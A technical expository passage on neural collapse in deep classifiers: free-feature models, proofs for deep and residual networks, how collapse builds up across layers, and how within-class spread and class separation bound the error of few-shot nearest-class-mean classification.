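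*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses this version, apart from an optional penalty on the bias. The $\lambda_W$ term is ordinary weight decay on the head, and the $\lambda_H$ term stands in for weight decay on all the other layers. Without some limit of this kind, we could lower the cross-entropy forever by making the features longer.

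Real training penalises weights, not features, so the penalty on features needs a justification. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) gave a heuristic one in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. Weight decay acts like a cap on the total squared weights, which limits the arrangements of features that the lower layers can produce. Because the set of possible arrangements is very complicated, Fang and colleagues replaced it with the simpler set of all arrangements whose average squared length stays below some threshold. They proved that collapse does not emerge in their model if the cap uses any power of the features' entries other than the square.

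### Why each class shrinks to a point

Hold the head fixed for a moment. Each feature vector then appears in only two terms, its own loss and its own penalty, so the best $h_{c,i}$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{Cm}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(Wh+b,\,c)+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|h\|^2 .$$

This function is the same for every example of class $c$. The cross-entropy is convex in the scores, the scores are linear in $h$, and the squared length is strictly convex in $h$. Their sum is therefore strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, where the features of all $m$ examples of the class end up. This argument works for any head, so within-class spread is zero at every point where the gradient vanishes, not only at the global minimum.

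We can also see this by replacing the features of a class with their mean. Because the loss is convex in the features, the average loss does not rise, and the average squared length falls by exactly the within-class spread. In the earlier example, class A had features $(4,1)$ and $(4,3)$, with an average squared length of 21. Their mean $(4,2)$ has a squared length of 20, and the difference of 1 is the spread. Kothapalli traces a related step to Wojtowytsch and E, who showed in 2020 that averaging a network's outputs within each class never raises the expected cross-entropy.

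Weight decay is essential here. Differences between features in directions orthogonal to all of a linear head's weight vectors don't change the head's output, so the loss alone doesn't limit spread in those directions. Weight decay penalizes that spread.

### Why the means spread into the simplex pattern

Only one vector per class is left to choose. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, found a short proof that the simplex pattern is the best choice when all the vectors have the same length. Let $u_c$ be the feature vector of class $c$, with length one, and suppose at first that the head's weights are $w_c=\alpha u_c$. The loss of class $c$ is

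$$\ell_c=\log\Big(1+\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{\alpha(u_{c'}^\top u_c-1)}\Big).$$

The exponential is convex, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average. For a given average cosine between $u_c$ and the other vectors, the loss is therefore lowest when all those cosines are equal. Write $U=\sum_c u_c$. The cosines between $u_c$ and the others add up to $U^\top u_c-1$, which gives

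$$\ell_c\ \ge\ \log\Big(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\frac{\alpha C}{C-1}}\,e^{\frac{\alpha}{C-1}U^\top u_c}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is a convex function of $U^\top u_c$. Its average over the classes is thus at least its value at the average of $U^\top u_c$, which is $\|U\|^2/C$. That number cannot be negative, so

$$\frac1C\sum_c\ell_c\ \ge\ \log\Big(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\frac{\alpha C}{C-1}}\Big).$$

The vectors reach this bound only if they sum to zero and each has the same cosine with all the others. Every cosine is then $-1/(C-1)$, which is the simplex pattern.

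The square and the tetrahedron from the last section have the same average cosine, so comparing their losses shows the effect of making the cosines equal. With $\alpha=1$ the average loss is 0.583 for the tetrahedron and 0.627 for the square. With $\alpha=5$ the losses are 0.0038 and 0.0134, so the square's is about three and a half times as large, because at larger scales the closest pairs of classes account for nearly all of the loss.

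Lu and Steinerberger then let the head vary too. For any weight vectors of length $\alpha$ the same lower bound holds, and only $w_c=\alpha u_c$ reaches it, so the alignment of the head with the means comes out of the proof as well. The equal lengths, on the other hand, are an assumption there. Fang and colleagues dropped it and capped only the average squared length, and equal lengths still came out as optimal. Zhu and colleagues replaced the caps by the penalties written above, and proved that with classes of equal size and $p\ge C$ every global minimum has this form, with

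$$h_{c,i}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H m}}\;w_c .$$

Substituting this form into the loss shows that, at the optimum, the head gives each wrong class a probability of $\sqrt{m\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. With $m=5{,}000$ examples per class, $\lambda_W=5\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_H=10^{-5}$, that is 0.005. Weaker decay enlarges the pattern without changing its shape and makes the predictions more confident. If the formula gives $1/C$ or more, the penalty outweighs the loss and the best solution sets all the features and weights to zero.

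### What gradient descent does in the model

Zhu and colleagues showed that training in the free-feature model does not get stuck away from the best solution, provided that $p>C$ and the classes have equal size. Every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles, so it ends at a collapsed solution.

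For example, the gradient vanishes where all features and weights are zero, but growing the head and the features together in a simplex pattern lowers the loss unless weight decay is too strong. Apart from weight decay, the loss depends on $W$ and $H$ only through the score matrix $WH$, and it is convex in that matrix. The smallest weight-decay penalty among all ways to factor a given score matrix into $W$ and $H$ is also convex in the matrix. The problem is therefore non-convex only because the scores are factored. When $p>C$, there is always a feature direction that the head does not use, and changing $W$ and $H$ along it can lower the loss from a critical point that is not a global minimum.

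Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction by training an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR10. SGD, Adam and LBFGS, which also uses curvature, all produced collapse. From this the group concluded that the loss and the network's capacity matter more than the optimiser. They also fixed the head to a simplex pattern from the start and cut the feature dimension to the number of classes, which saved over 20% of the memory with no loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues later found misaligned heads with AdamW, but this does not contradict the theorem, which is about the penalised loss that AdamW does not minimise.

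Features in the model can also collapse without weight decay. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020), which gave the model its usual name, used the squared loss alone and started the head and the features very close to zero. In that regime the gradient on a feature vector depends only on its class, so the differences between examples of a class stay the same. Meanwhile, the class means and the head's weights reinforce each other and grow like $e^{\sqrt m\,t}$, where $t$ is the training time. The spread within each class becomes negligible compared with the distances between the means, though it never disappears. In the paper's simulations, with three classes, three examples of each and 15 features, smaller starting values brought the end state closer to exact collapse.

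### What the model leaves out

The main objection to the free-feature model is that it contains no images and no network. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that their features exist only for the training examples, so the model cannot generalise to a test set. Fang and colleagues reply that the data affect the model through the threshold on the features' length, but a single threshold can reflect very little of what distinguishes one dataset from another.

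The model adds no penalty for putting two very different photographs at the same point. In a real network, the lower layers need particular weights to do that, and weight decay penalizes those weights. The size of this penalty depends on the images and the architecture, so the true optimum may not be collapsed. The model also predicts collapse for every balanced dataset and every network with enough capacity, so it cannot explain why networks collapse far more completely on MNIST than on ImageNet.

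Zhu and colleagues trained large networks on images with random labels, and the features still collapsed. This supports the model's assumption that large networks can put features almost anywhere. But no network can predict random labels for new images better than chance, so collapse on the training images doesn't by itself guarantee accuracy on test images.

### Proofs for networks trained from end to end

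Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, partly answered the objection with a proof about gradient descent on all the weights of a network that takes the actual inputs. Their networks end in at least two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them, and are trained with the squared loss and weight decay.

The argument has two ingredients. Suppose that the network nearly fits its labels, so that its outputs are almost the same for all examples of a class. The features one layer earlier could still differ within a class, but only in directions that the final weight matrix $W_L$ ignores. The other ingredient closes this loophole. Call two consecutive linear layers balanced if

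$$W_L^\top W_L = W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top .$$

The left side describes the directions that affect the last layer's output, and the right side describes the directions that the previous layer's features can take. When the two sides are equal, these directions are the same, so any within-class variation in the features changes the last layer's output.

Weight decay produces the balance. Let $D$ be the difference between the two sides. In the limit of small training steps, the gradient of the loss changes both sides by the same amount and cancels out of $D$. Only the weight decay $\lambda$ remains, and it gives

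$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-2\lambda D,\qquad D(t)=e^{-2\lambda t}D(0).$$

Any initial imbalance in the network shrinks exponentially. Weight decay acts on the weights here, as in real training, whereas in the free-feature model it acts on the features' length.

Jacot and colleagues' proof of the symmetric pattern requires the last weight matrix to stretch all of its directions by nearly equal factors. Balanced layers divide the stretching equally, so if the whole linear part stretches one direction 16 times as much as another, each layer has a ratio of 2 when there are four linear layers and about 1.4 when there are eight. More linear layers therefore give more symmetric means, as long as the ratio for the whole linear part stays bounded. Jacot and colleagues proved that the ratio stays bounded near a global minimum, and for networks that nearly fit their labels and remain stable under large learning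 rates. Without bias terms, the means become equally long and at right angles to each other, and centring them gives a simplex pattern.

Their experiments were consistent with this. They put between one and six linear layers on top of a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR10. As they added layers, the last layer's class means became more symmetric, while NC1 changed little.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, however. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, which for CIFAR10 means 50,000, and later layers must not get wider. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which rules out the usual ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). The starting weights must also satisfy a special condition. Ordinary classifiers have only one linear layer at the end, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most networks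 in use.

Súkeník and colleagues took a different approach for ResNets and transformers, asking how much weight a deep network needs to move its features to the free-feature optimum. The answer relies on residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. For example, suppose a one-dimensional network must multiply its input by $e^2\approx7.4$. A single block that multiplies by $1+x$ needs $x=6.4$, with a squared weight of 41. Ten blocks need $x=0.22$ each, and their squared weights add up to 0.49. With a hundred blocks the total is 0.04. The total falls like $1/L$ for $L$ blocks, so a very deep network can move its features almost anywhere with almost no weight penalty.

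They proved that as the number of blocks $L$ grows, the best solutions for the whole network approach the best solutions of a free-feature model with fixed-length features. For the cross-entropy and squared losses, the free-feature model's best solutions are collapsed. The distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt L$, which fits their finding that deeper networks collapse more completely. The assumptions about the data are mild. Classes must be the same size, and identical inputs must have the same label. The second assumption fails when a language model learns to predict the next word, because the same text can continue in many ways.

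The theorem describes the best solutions but does not show that gradient descent finds them. It also requires blocks with one linear layer each, whereas standard transformer blocks have two. With two, a block multiplies by $1+x^2$, and the total squared weight needed stays roughly constant as blocks are added. Collapse is then optimal only if the weight decay on the blocks shrinks as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which, with constant weight decay, even very deep networks do not collapse at the optimum.

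The theorem also does not constrain where a network would put an unfamiliar image. To show that moving the features adds little to the training objective, Súkeník and colleagues build a network that moves the training examples to their destinations one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each. A network that worked this way would have memorised its training set.

### How collapse builds up through the layers

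Features collapse gradually across layers. Two 2023 papers, one by He and Su and one by Rangamani and colleagues, reported that the ratio of within-class to between-class variation falls from layer to layer in trained networks. The free-feature model cannot describe this because it has no layers below the features.

The model can be extended by keeping the last few layers and treating the features below them as free variables. In 2024 Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli showed that with many classes, collapse is not the best solution of this deeper model. But their 2025 paper shows that in networks with residual connections, the best solution collapses the features early and sets the later blocks to zero, which passes the collapsed features on unchanged. As depth goes to infinity, any fixed number of final layers collapses. They have no proof of this for a fixed fraction of the layers, such as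 the last tenth.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived how much each layer contributes in a simple case. Their networks have $L$ hidden layers of width $N$ and no nonlinearities, and they calculate the most probable features after training, given random Gaussian starting beliefs about the weights. They measure collapse by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$, a simpler ratio than Papyan and colleagues' NC1. Apart from a scale factor common to both kinds of variation, each layer multiplies the within-class part by $1-C/N$ and the between-class part by $1+(r-C)/N$, so the ratio after layer $l$ is

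$$\text{NC1}^{(l)}=\text{NC1}^{(0)}\left(\frac{1-C/N}{1+(r-C)/N}\right)^{l}\approx\text{NC1}^{(0)}\left(1-\frac rN\right)^{l}.$$

Every layer shrinks the ratio by the same factor. This factor depends on $r$, the class size $m$ divided by the strength of the between-class signal in the last hidden layer, so a weaker signal makes each layer shrink the ratio more. With five classes, a width of 256 and $r=16$, each layer shrinks the ratio by about 6%, leaving about 37% of it after 16 layers.

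Over the whole network, the ratio shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-rL/N}$. Here $r$ itself depends on the depth and width, but Gawade and colleagues solved for it and found that at large width it depends on them only through $L/N$. Doubling both the depth and the width therefore hardly changes the total compression, while making a network wider at the same depth weakens it. The result predicts which networks collapse more, which the free-feature model does not do.

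The law holds exactly only for very regular data. Gawade and colleagues assume that swapping two examples of a class, or swapping two classes, leaves all the inner products between inputs unchanged. The class means then already form a simplex pattern in the input, so the law explains the shrinking spread but not the symmetry. Data sampled from four Gaussian classes satisfy this assumption only approximately, but linear networks trained on them still followed the predicted factor after a slower start in the first layers. For a small nonlinear network on a harder problem, an approximate version of the theory was most accurate at the first hidden layer and underestimated the collapse in deeper layers.

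### Why the spread keeps falling after the loss is small

Papyan and colleagues saw NC1 fall long after the networks had stopped making errors. The equation for the imbalance $D$ explains the delay. In the proof by Jacot and colleagues, the loss first falls exponentially to a small value in time proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$. The linear layers then become balanced in time proportional to $1/\lambda$. With weak weight decay (small $\lambda$), balancing takes far longer than the initial fall in loss.

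Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, built on this proof to compare the two times. With step size $\eta$, fitting the training set takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, regardless of the weight decay $\lambda$, while the within-class spread takes on the order of $1/(\lambda\eta)$ steps to vanish. For $\lambda=5\times10^{-4}$, as in Papyan and colleagues' smaller experiments, and a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent needs about 46,000 steps to cut the imbalance by a factor of 100, and halving the weight decay would double that number.

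Sakamoto and Sato use this delay to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but improves on test data only much later. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, with starting weights eight times their usual size. Soon after the network had fitted the training images, the test images of each class were still widely scattered in feature space, and many were misclassified. By step 100,000 the training images had collapsed to tight points, the test images had drawn together, and test accuracy had reached 88%. The spread within classes fell as test accuracy rose, rather than when the network fitted the training set, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

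This is good evidence about timing, but the setting is artificial. Networks on MNIST learn without much delay when their starting weights aren't oversized, and 88% is a poor score for this dataset. The match between spread and accuracy is also only a correlation, since weight decay changes much else in the network.

Sakamoto and Sato also address the gap that the free-feature model leaves between training images and new ones. They measure within-class spread relative to the squared length of the longest feature vector, and prove that the spread over the training images differs from the spread over all possible images of the same class by at most an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. So with enough examples per class, collapse on the training set carries over to new images, provided they come from the same classes as the training images. The number of examples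 needed depends on the product of the largest stretching factors of all the layers, divided by the size of the features. In a deep network this product can be so large that the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

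## How spread and separation set the error of the nearest-class-mean rule

Training brings the features of each class closer together, but some spread always remains, and new images usually scatter more widely than training images. The error this causes depends on the direction of the spread. Spread along the line between two class means moves some inputs towards the wrong mean. Spread in other directions is harmless when we know the means exactly, but matters when we have to estimate them from a few labelled examples.

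### Two classes with known means

Take two classes, A and B, whose means are a distance $d$ apart, and let $u$ be the vector of length one that points from A's mean to B's. An input from class A has features $h$. The rule compares its squared distances to the two means, and expanding the squares gives

$$\|h-\mu_B\|^2-\|h-\mu_A\|^2=d^2-2dX,\qquad X=u^\top(h-\mu_A).$$

$X$ is how far the input lies from its own class mean in the direction of the other mean. The rule misclassifies the input when $X$ is larger than $d/2$, half the distance between the means. Moving the input at right angles to the line through the two means changes both squared distances by the same amount, so it has no effect on the decision.

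The error therefore depends only on how often $X$ exceeds half the gap. Let $\sigma_A^2$ be the variance of $X$ and $\Sigma_A$ the covariance matrix of A's features. The directional class-distance normalised variance (directional CDNV) is the variance along the line divided by the squared gap:

$$\tilde V_A=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{d^2}=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_A u}{d^2}.$$

The boundary lies $d/(2\sigma_A)=1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V_A})$ standard deviations from A's mean. If $X$ follows a normal distribution, the error on class A is $H\big(1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V_A})\big)$, where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$.

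Real features need not be normal, but Cantelli's inequality limits the error for any distribution with the same variance. Pick a number $s\ge0$. Whenever $X$ reaches $d/2$, the square $(X+s)^2$ is at least $(d/2+s)^2$, so

$$P\big(X\ge \tfrac d2\big)\le\frac{E\big[(X+s)^2\big]}{(d/2+s)^2}=\frac{\sigma_A^2+s^2}{(d/2+s)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s=2\sigma_A^2/d$, where it becomes

$$P\big(X\ge\tfrac d2\big)\le\frac{4\tilde V_A}{1+4\tilde V_A}\le4\tilde V_A .$$

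The 4 comes from squaring the half in "half the gap". Luthra and colleagues show that no smaller constant works if we know only the variance. Suppose the gap is 10 and the directional CDNV is 0.01. Suppose also that 3.8% of A's inputs lie exactly halfway to B, at $X=5$, and all the others lie slightly on the other side of A's mean, at $X=-0.2$. Then $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, as required, and the share of inputs that reach the boundary is exactly the share that the bound allows. A class with a few very atypical images could look something like this.

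| Directional CDNV | Distance to boundary (standard deviations) | Error if $X$ is normal | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 0.0625 | 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.00003% | 3.8% |

With more than two classes, the rule misclassifies an input only if the input is closer to another class's mean than to its own. The error rate on a class is therefore at most the sum of its two-class error rates against each of the other classes.

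If the class means form a simplex pattern and the clusters are round within the span of the means, the directional CDNV equals $\text{NC1}/(2(C-1))$.

### Variance in one direction and variance in all of them

The ordinary CDNV counts the variance in every direction. Writing $v_A$ for the within-class spread of class A, it is

$$V_A=\frac{v_A}{d^2}.$$

The literature has three versions of this ratio. Galanti and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with the average of the two classes' variances in the numerator, then switched to the variance of a single class in their 2022 paper, as in the formula above. Luthra and colleagues add the two variances, which doubles the ratio when the classes have equal variance.

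The CDNV and the directional CDNV can be very different. Suppose that features have 100 dimensions, that both classes have variance 1 in every direction, and that their means are 10 apart. Each class has a total variance of 100 and the squared gap is 100, so the CDNV is 1. A typical input is then as far from its own mean as the two means are from each other. But the variance along the line through the means is only 1, so the directional CDNV is 0.01. With known means and normal features, the rule misclassifies about three inputs in ten million.

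Since the variance along one line can't exceed the total variance, $4V_A/(1+4V_A)$ is also a valid limit on the error. In this example it is 80%, which is useless. In their 2021 paper, Galanti and colleagues bounded the average error over $k$ classes and $n$ labelled examples of each by

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\Big(1+\frac1n\Big).$$

For two classes and a CDNV of 1, this bound is above 100% however many examples we have. They replaced the 1 in the bracket with $1/p$ for spherically symmetric features, which scatter equally in all $p$ directions. This improves the bound because a round cloud has only $1/p$ of its variance along any given line, so its directional CDNV is $V/p$. For normal, spherical clouds they also proved a bound that shrinks exponentially in $p/V$. These refinements apply only to round clouds, while the directional CDNV handles clouds of any shape.

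The bound from the directional CDNV can also overstate the error. Galanti and colleagues (2022) give a two-dimensional example in which the features of each class are spread evenly around a circle of radius $R/2$, with the circles centred at $(-R,0)$ and $(R,0)$. Each class has variance $R^2/4$ and the squared gap between the means is $4R^2$, so the CDNV is $1/16$. Half of the variance lies along the line between the means, so the directional CDNV is $1/32$, and Cantelli's inequality allows an error of up to 11%. The true error is zero, because every point is within $R/2$ of its class mean and the boundary is $R$ from each mean.

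The rule also makes no mistakes here with a single labelled example per class, because two points on the same circle are at most $R$ apart and two points on different circles are at least $R$ apart. Galanti and colleagues use this case to motivate a bound with two parts, the share of inputs within some margin of the boundary and a term that goes to zero as the number of examples grows. Here only the second part remains. Variance can't capture this perfect separation, because it measures how far points typically lie from their mean, not whether any of them crosses the boundary.

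### What it costs to estimate the means

In a few-shot task we don't know the class means. We have $n$ labelled examples of each class and use their averages, which miss the true means by errors $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. Each error has average zero and covariance $\Sigma/n$. Write $e=h-\mu_A$ for the input's own deviation from its class mean. The difference between the two squared distances, which we can call the margin, becomes

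$$\Delta=d^2-2dX+2d\,u^\top\delta_B-2e^\top(\delta_B-\delta_A)+\|\delta_B\|^2-\|\delta_A\|^2 .$$

The rule classifies the input correctly when $\Delta$ is positive. The first two terms are the same as before. In the third term, an error in B's mean along the line moves B closer or further away. Unlike the first three terms, the fourth involves every direction. If an estimated mean is off in the same sideways direction as the input, the two are closer than they should be. The last two terms come from the lengths of the errors.

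The average margin is

$$E[\Delta]=d^2+\frac{v_B-v_A}{n}.$$

This formula shows why a class with a large spread loses points when $n$ is small. The average squared distance between class A's estimated and true means is $v_A/n$. In many dimensions, nearly all of this error is at right angles to the direction of any given input, so it adds about $v_A/n$ to the squared distance from every input to A's estimated mean. For class B, the addition is about $v_B/n$. The addition is larger for the class with the larger spread, so the rule assigns some of that class's inputs to the tighter class.

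This effect can be severe. Suppose there are still 100 dimensions and a gap of 10, but class A has a variance of 2 in every direction and class B has a variance of 0.5. With known means, the boundary is 3.5 standard deviations from A's mean, and the rule misclassifies about 0.02% of A's inputs. With one example of each class, the average margin for A's inputs is $100+50-200=-50$. A normal approximation puts the error on class A at about 79%, which is worse than guessing, while the error on class B is almost zero. Five examples of each class raise the average margin to 70 and cut the error on A to about 2.5%.

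When the spreads are equal, the average margin is $d^2$, and the error depends on how much the margin varies. The table shows the variance of each random part of the margin for the original example, where both classes have variance 1 in all 100 directions. It assumes normal features.

| Source of variation in the margin | Any $n$ | $n=1$ | $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input's deviation along the line | $4d^2\sigma^2$ | 400 | 400 |
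| Error in B's mean along the line | $4d^2\sigma^2/n$ | 400 | 80 |
| The input's deviation combined with the errors in both means | $8\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n$ | 800 | 160 |
| Lengths of the errors in the means | $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n^2$ | 400 | 16 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 656 |

These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With one example, the average margin of 100 is $100/\sqrt{2000}=2.24$ standard deviations above zero, which gives an error of about 1.3%. With five examples, it is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, and the error is about 0.005%.

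The margin is not exactly normal, but for round normal clouds of equal size we can calculate the error exactly. Factor the margin as

$$\Delta=(\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B)^\top(2h-\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B),$$

where the hats mark estimated means. The two factors are independent of each other, so for any given pair of estimated means the margin is normal. If $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated line and the true line, the error is $H\big(d\cos\theta/\sqrt{4+2/n}\big)$. Averaging this over the random angle gives 1.1% for one example and 0.003% for five, slightly better than the normal approximation.

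With one example per class, the line between the two estimated means is typically about 55 degrees away from the line between the true means, and with five examples it is still 32 degrees away. The rule works anyway because an input's deviation from its class mean has a total length of about 10 but extends only about 1 along any single line, including a badly tilted one.

### The number of directions that the spread fills

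Now suppose the gap is still 10 and the variance along the line between the means is still 1, but the other 99 units of variance all lie in a single direction at right angles to that line. The CDNV, the directional CDNV and the error with known means don't change: they are 1, 0.01 and about three in ten million. But the error is now about 28% with one labelled example per class and about 15% with five. Two inputs of the same class typically differ by about 14 units in the sideways direction, which is more than the gap between the classes, so the rule often picks the class whose labelled example happens to be closer in that direction.

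The few-shot error therefore depends on a third quantity, the number of directions over which the spread extends. The usual measure is the participation ratio,

$$D=\frac{v^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

which is 100 in the original example and about 1 in the squeezed one. For two classes with the same covariance matrix, the table's variances combine into

$$\text{error}\approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\tilde V+\dfrac{\tilde V}{n}+\dfrac{2V^2}{nD}+\dfrac{V^2}{n^2D}}}\right).$$

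As $n$ grows, every term under the root except the first vanishes, so the directional CDNV sets the error that remains with unlimited examples. The ordinary CDNV affects the error only through the estimated means, where it is divided by $nD$, so a large CDNV adds little error if the variance is spread over many directions. The terms that depend on $n$ shrink to the size of the first term at about three or four examples per class in the original example, and at about 200 in the squeezed one. The errors of 28% and 15% come from a direct calculation, because the formula is a poor approximation when $D$ is close to 1 and the margin is far from normal.

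Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula of this kind to explain how brains and networks learn new categories from a few examples. They write the error on class $a$ as $H(\text{SNR}_a)$, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}_a=\frac12\,\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2+(R_b^2/R_a^2-1)/n}{\sqrt{D_a^{-1}/n+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2/n+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2}} .$$

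$R_a$ is the radius of class $a$'s cloud, and the signal $\|\Delta x_0\|^2$ is the squared distance between the means divided by $R_a^2$. If we take $R_a^2$ to be the total variance, the signal is one divided by the CDNV. The term with $R_b^2/R_a^2$ is the penalty, derived above, on the class with the larger spread. The matrix $U_a$ holds the directions in which class $a$ varies, scaled by how much it varies in each, so $\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2$ measures how much the class varies along the line between the means. With unlimited examples, the ratio approaches $1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V_a})$, the number of standard deviations in the known-means case.

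The formula omits two terms of the full variance. One comes from the lengths of the errors in the means, and the other is larger when the two classes vary in the same directions. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a 2026 student review, gives the full expression from the supplement of Sorscher and colleagues. The omitted terms matter in the 100-dimensional case, where the classes share all their directions. With one example, the short formula predicts an error of about 0.2%, while the exact calculation gives 1.1%. Sorscher and colleagues report that the overlap between classes is small in real networks. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* keeps the overlap term in the formula.

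Simulations support the general account, with some exceptions. Sorscher and colleagues simulated classes shaped like high-dimensional ellipsoids and varied the gap, the relative size, the dimension and the overlap one at a time. The predicted errors matched the simulated ones for 1, 2, 5 and unlimited examples. Kishida simulated clouds with between 5 and 40 directions of variation. The errors followed the simplified formula while noise in the estimated means dominated, but were lower than it predicted when there were many examples.

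### Testing the formula on real features

Sorscher and colleagues then used a 50-layer ResNet trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They picked 1,000 other classes from the full ImageNet collection, with 500 images of each, and tested the NCM rule on every pair of new classes. It was right 92.0% of the time with one labelled example per class and 98.6% with five. With five examples, its accuracy was 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the features of an untrained network.

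These accuracies are much higher than those on Mini-ImageNet in earlier sections, mainly because two-way tasks are easier than five-way ones. Predicting which pairs are difficult is a harder test of the theory. Sorscher and colleagues measured the geometry of each pair, used the formula to predict its error, and found that the predictions closely matched the measured errors. They also found that the error can differ between the two classes in a pair, as the formula predicts. In distinguishing prairie gentian from plumbago with one example of each, the rule correctly classified 87% of the prairie gentian photographs but only 44% of the plumbago photographs.

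The formula also predicted errors when the features were neural activity recorded in monkeys. The recordings covered 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and 64 computer-generated objects. With five examples of each object, the NCM rule distinguished pairs of objects with 84% accuracy, compared with 93% for the ResNet on the same images. The formula thus holds for features that were not trained with a classification loss.

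Several of the group's other results follow from the same geometry. The features of a new class in the ResNet varied over about 35 directions, so using a random 200 of the 2,048 features lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 8%. Accuracy on new classes rose steadily across the network's layers. The early layers raised it by spreading the variation over many more directions and reducing its overlap with the lines between classes. The last few layers raised it by pushing the means apart, although they also reduced the number of directions and slightly increased the overlap.

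They also compared the NCM rule with two alternatives. A rule that copies the label of the single closest example did worse with few examples. The number of examples it needs to match the NCM rule grows exponentially with the dimension $D$, roughly as $e^{D/10}$ in their fit, or about 33 per class for 35 directions. A max-margin head did about as well as the NCM rule with up to eight examples per class and better with more. It can tilt its boundary away from directions in which the classes vary a lot, whereas the NCM boundary is always at right angles to the line between the means. The NCM rule can therefore keep making mistakes with unlimited data even when a linear boundary would separate the classes perfectly. Correcting the distances for uneven spread is one remedy.

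Another experiment replaced the labelled images with the classes' names. Sorscher and colleagues took vectors for the names of the 1,000 trained classes from GloVe, a model that derives word vectors from which words occur together in text. They found the rotation, shift and rescaling that best mapped these vectors onto the class means, then applied the same mapping to the name vectors of the new classes and used the results as class means. This reached 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than one image per class but worse than two or more. The means from names were further from the true means than single images were, but the lines between them ran in directions along which the classes varied less.

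### A guarantee for any distribution

The signal-to-noise formula is an approximation that relies on the margin being nearly normal. Luthra and colleagues prove a bound that makes no such assumption. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$, $\tilde V_{ij}$ for the directional CDNV of class $i$ along the line to class $j$, and $S_{ij}=(v_i+v_j)/d_{ij}^2$ for their summed version of the CDNV. For $k$ classes and $n\ge10$ examples of each, the average error of the NCM rule is at most

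$$\frac1k\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{4\tilde V_{ij}+\left(\sqrt{E_1}+\sqrt{E_2}+\sqrt{E_3}\right)^2}{\left(1+\dfrac{v_j-v_i}{n\,d_{ij}^2}\right)^2},$$

with

$$E_1=\frac4n\Big(S_{ij}^2+\frac{S_{ij}}4\Big),\qquad E_2=\frac{S_{ij}}n,\qquad E_3=\frac{\Theta_{ij}+2(n-1)S_{ij}^2}{n^3}.$$

$\Theta_{ij}$ is the average fourth power of the distance to the class mean, summed over the two classes and divided by $d_{ij}^4$. It is large when a class has a few extreme outliers. The bound assumes that the average margin is positive for every pair of classes, which excludes cases like the one where the widely spread class had 79% error.

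The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a negative margin by the margin's variance divided by the square of its average. The input's deviation along the line is uncorrelated with everything that involves the estimated means, so it contributes a separate variance term, $4\tilde V_{ij}$. Luthra and colleagues bound the rest of the variance by the three $E$ terms, all of which vanish as $n$ grows. $E_1$ covers the input's deviation combined with the errors in the means, $E_2$ covers the errors along the line, and $E_3$ covers the lengths of the errors. The denominator accounts for the advantage of the class with the smaller spread.

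With unlimited examples, the bound becomes $4\tilde V_{ij}$ for each pair, and the constant 4 is the best possible. An earlier bound by Luthra, Yang and Galanti had about 8 in place of 4, and its corrections shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$. In the 100-dimensional example with 100 labelled examples of each class, the earlier bound on the error is an uninformative 290%, and the new one is 39%.

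With ten examples, even the new bound is about 430%, while the true error here is well under one in a million. The bound is this loose mainly because the proof replaces $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ with the larger $v^2$, which allows for all the spread lying in one direction. The bound therefore has to hold for the squeezed example as well as the round one, and it does not tighten in high dimension. The signal-to-noise formula is better for estimating the error, while the bound is useful when a limit must hold for any distribution.

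### What happens in training without labels

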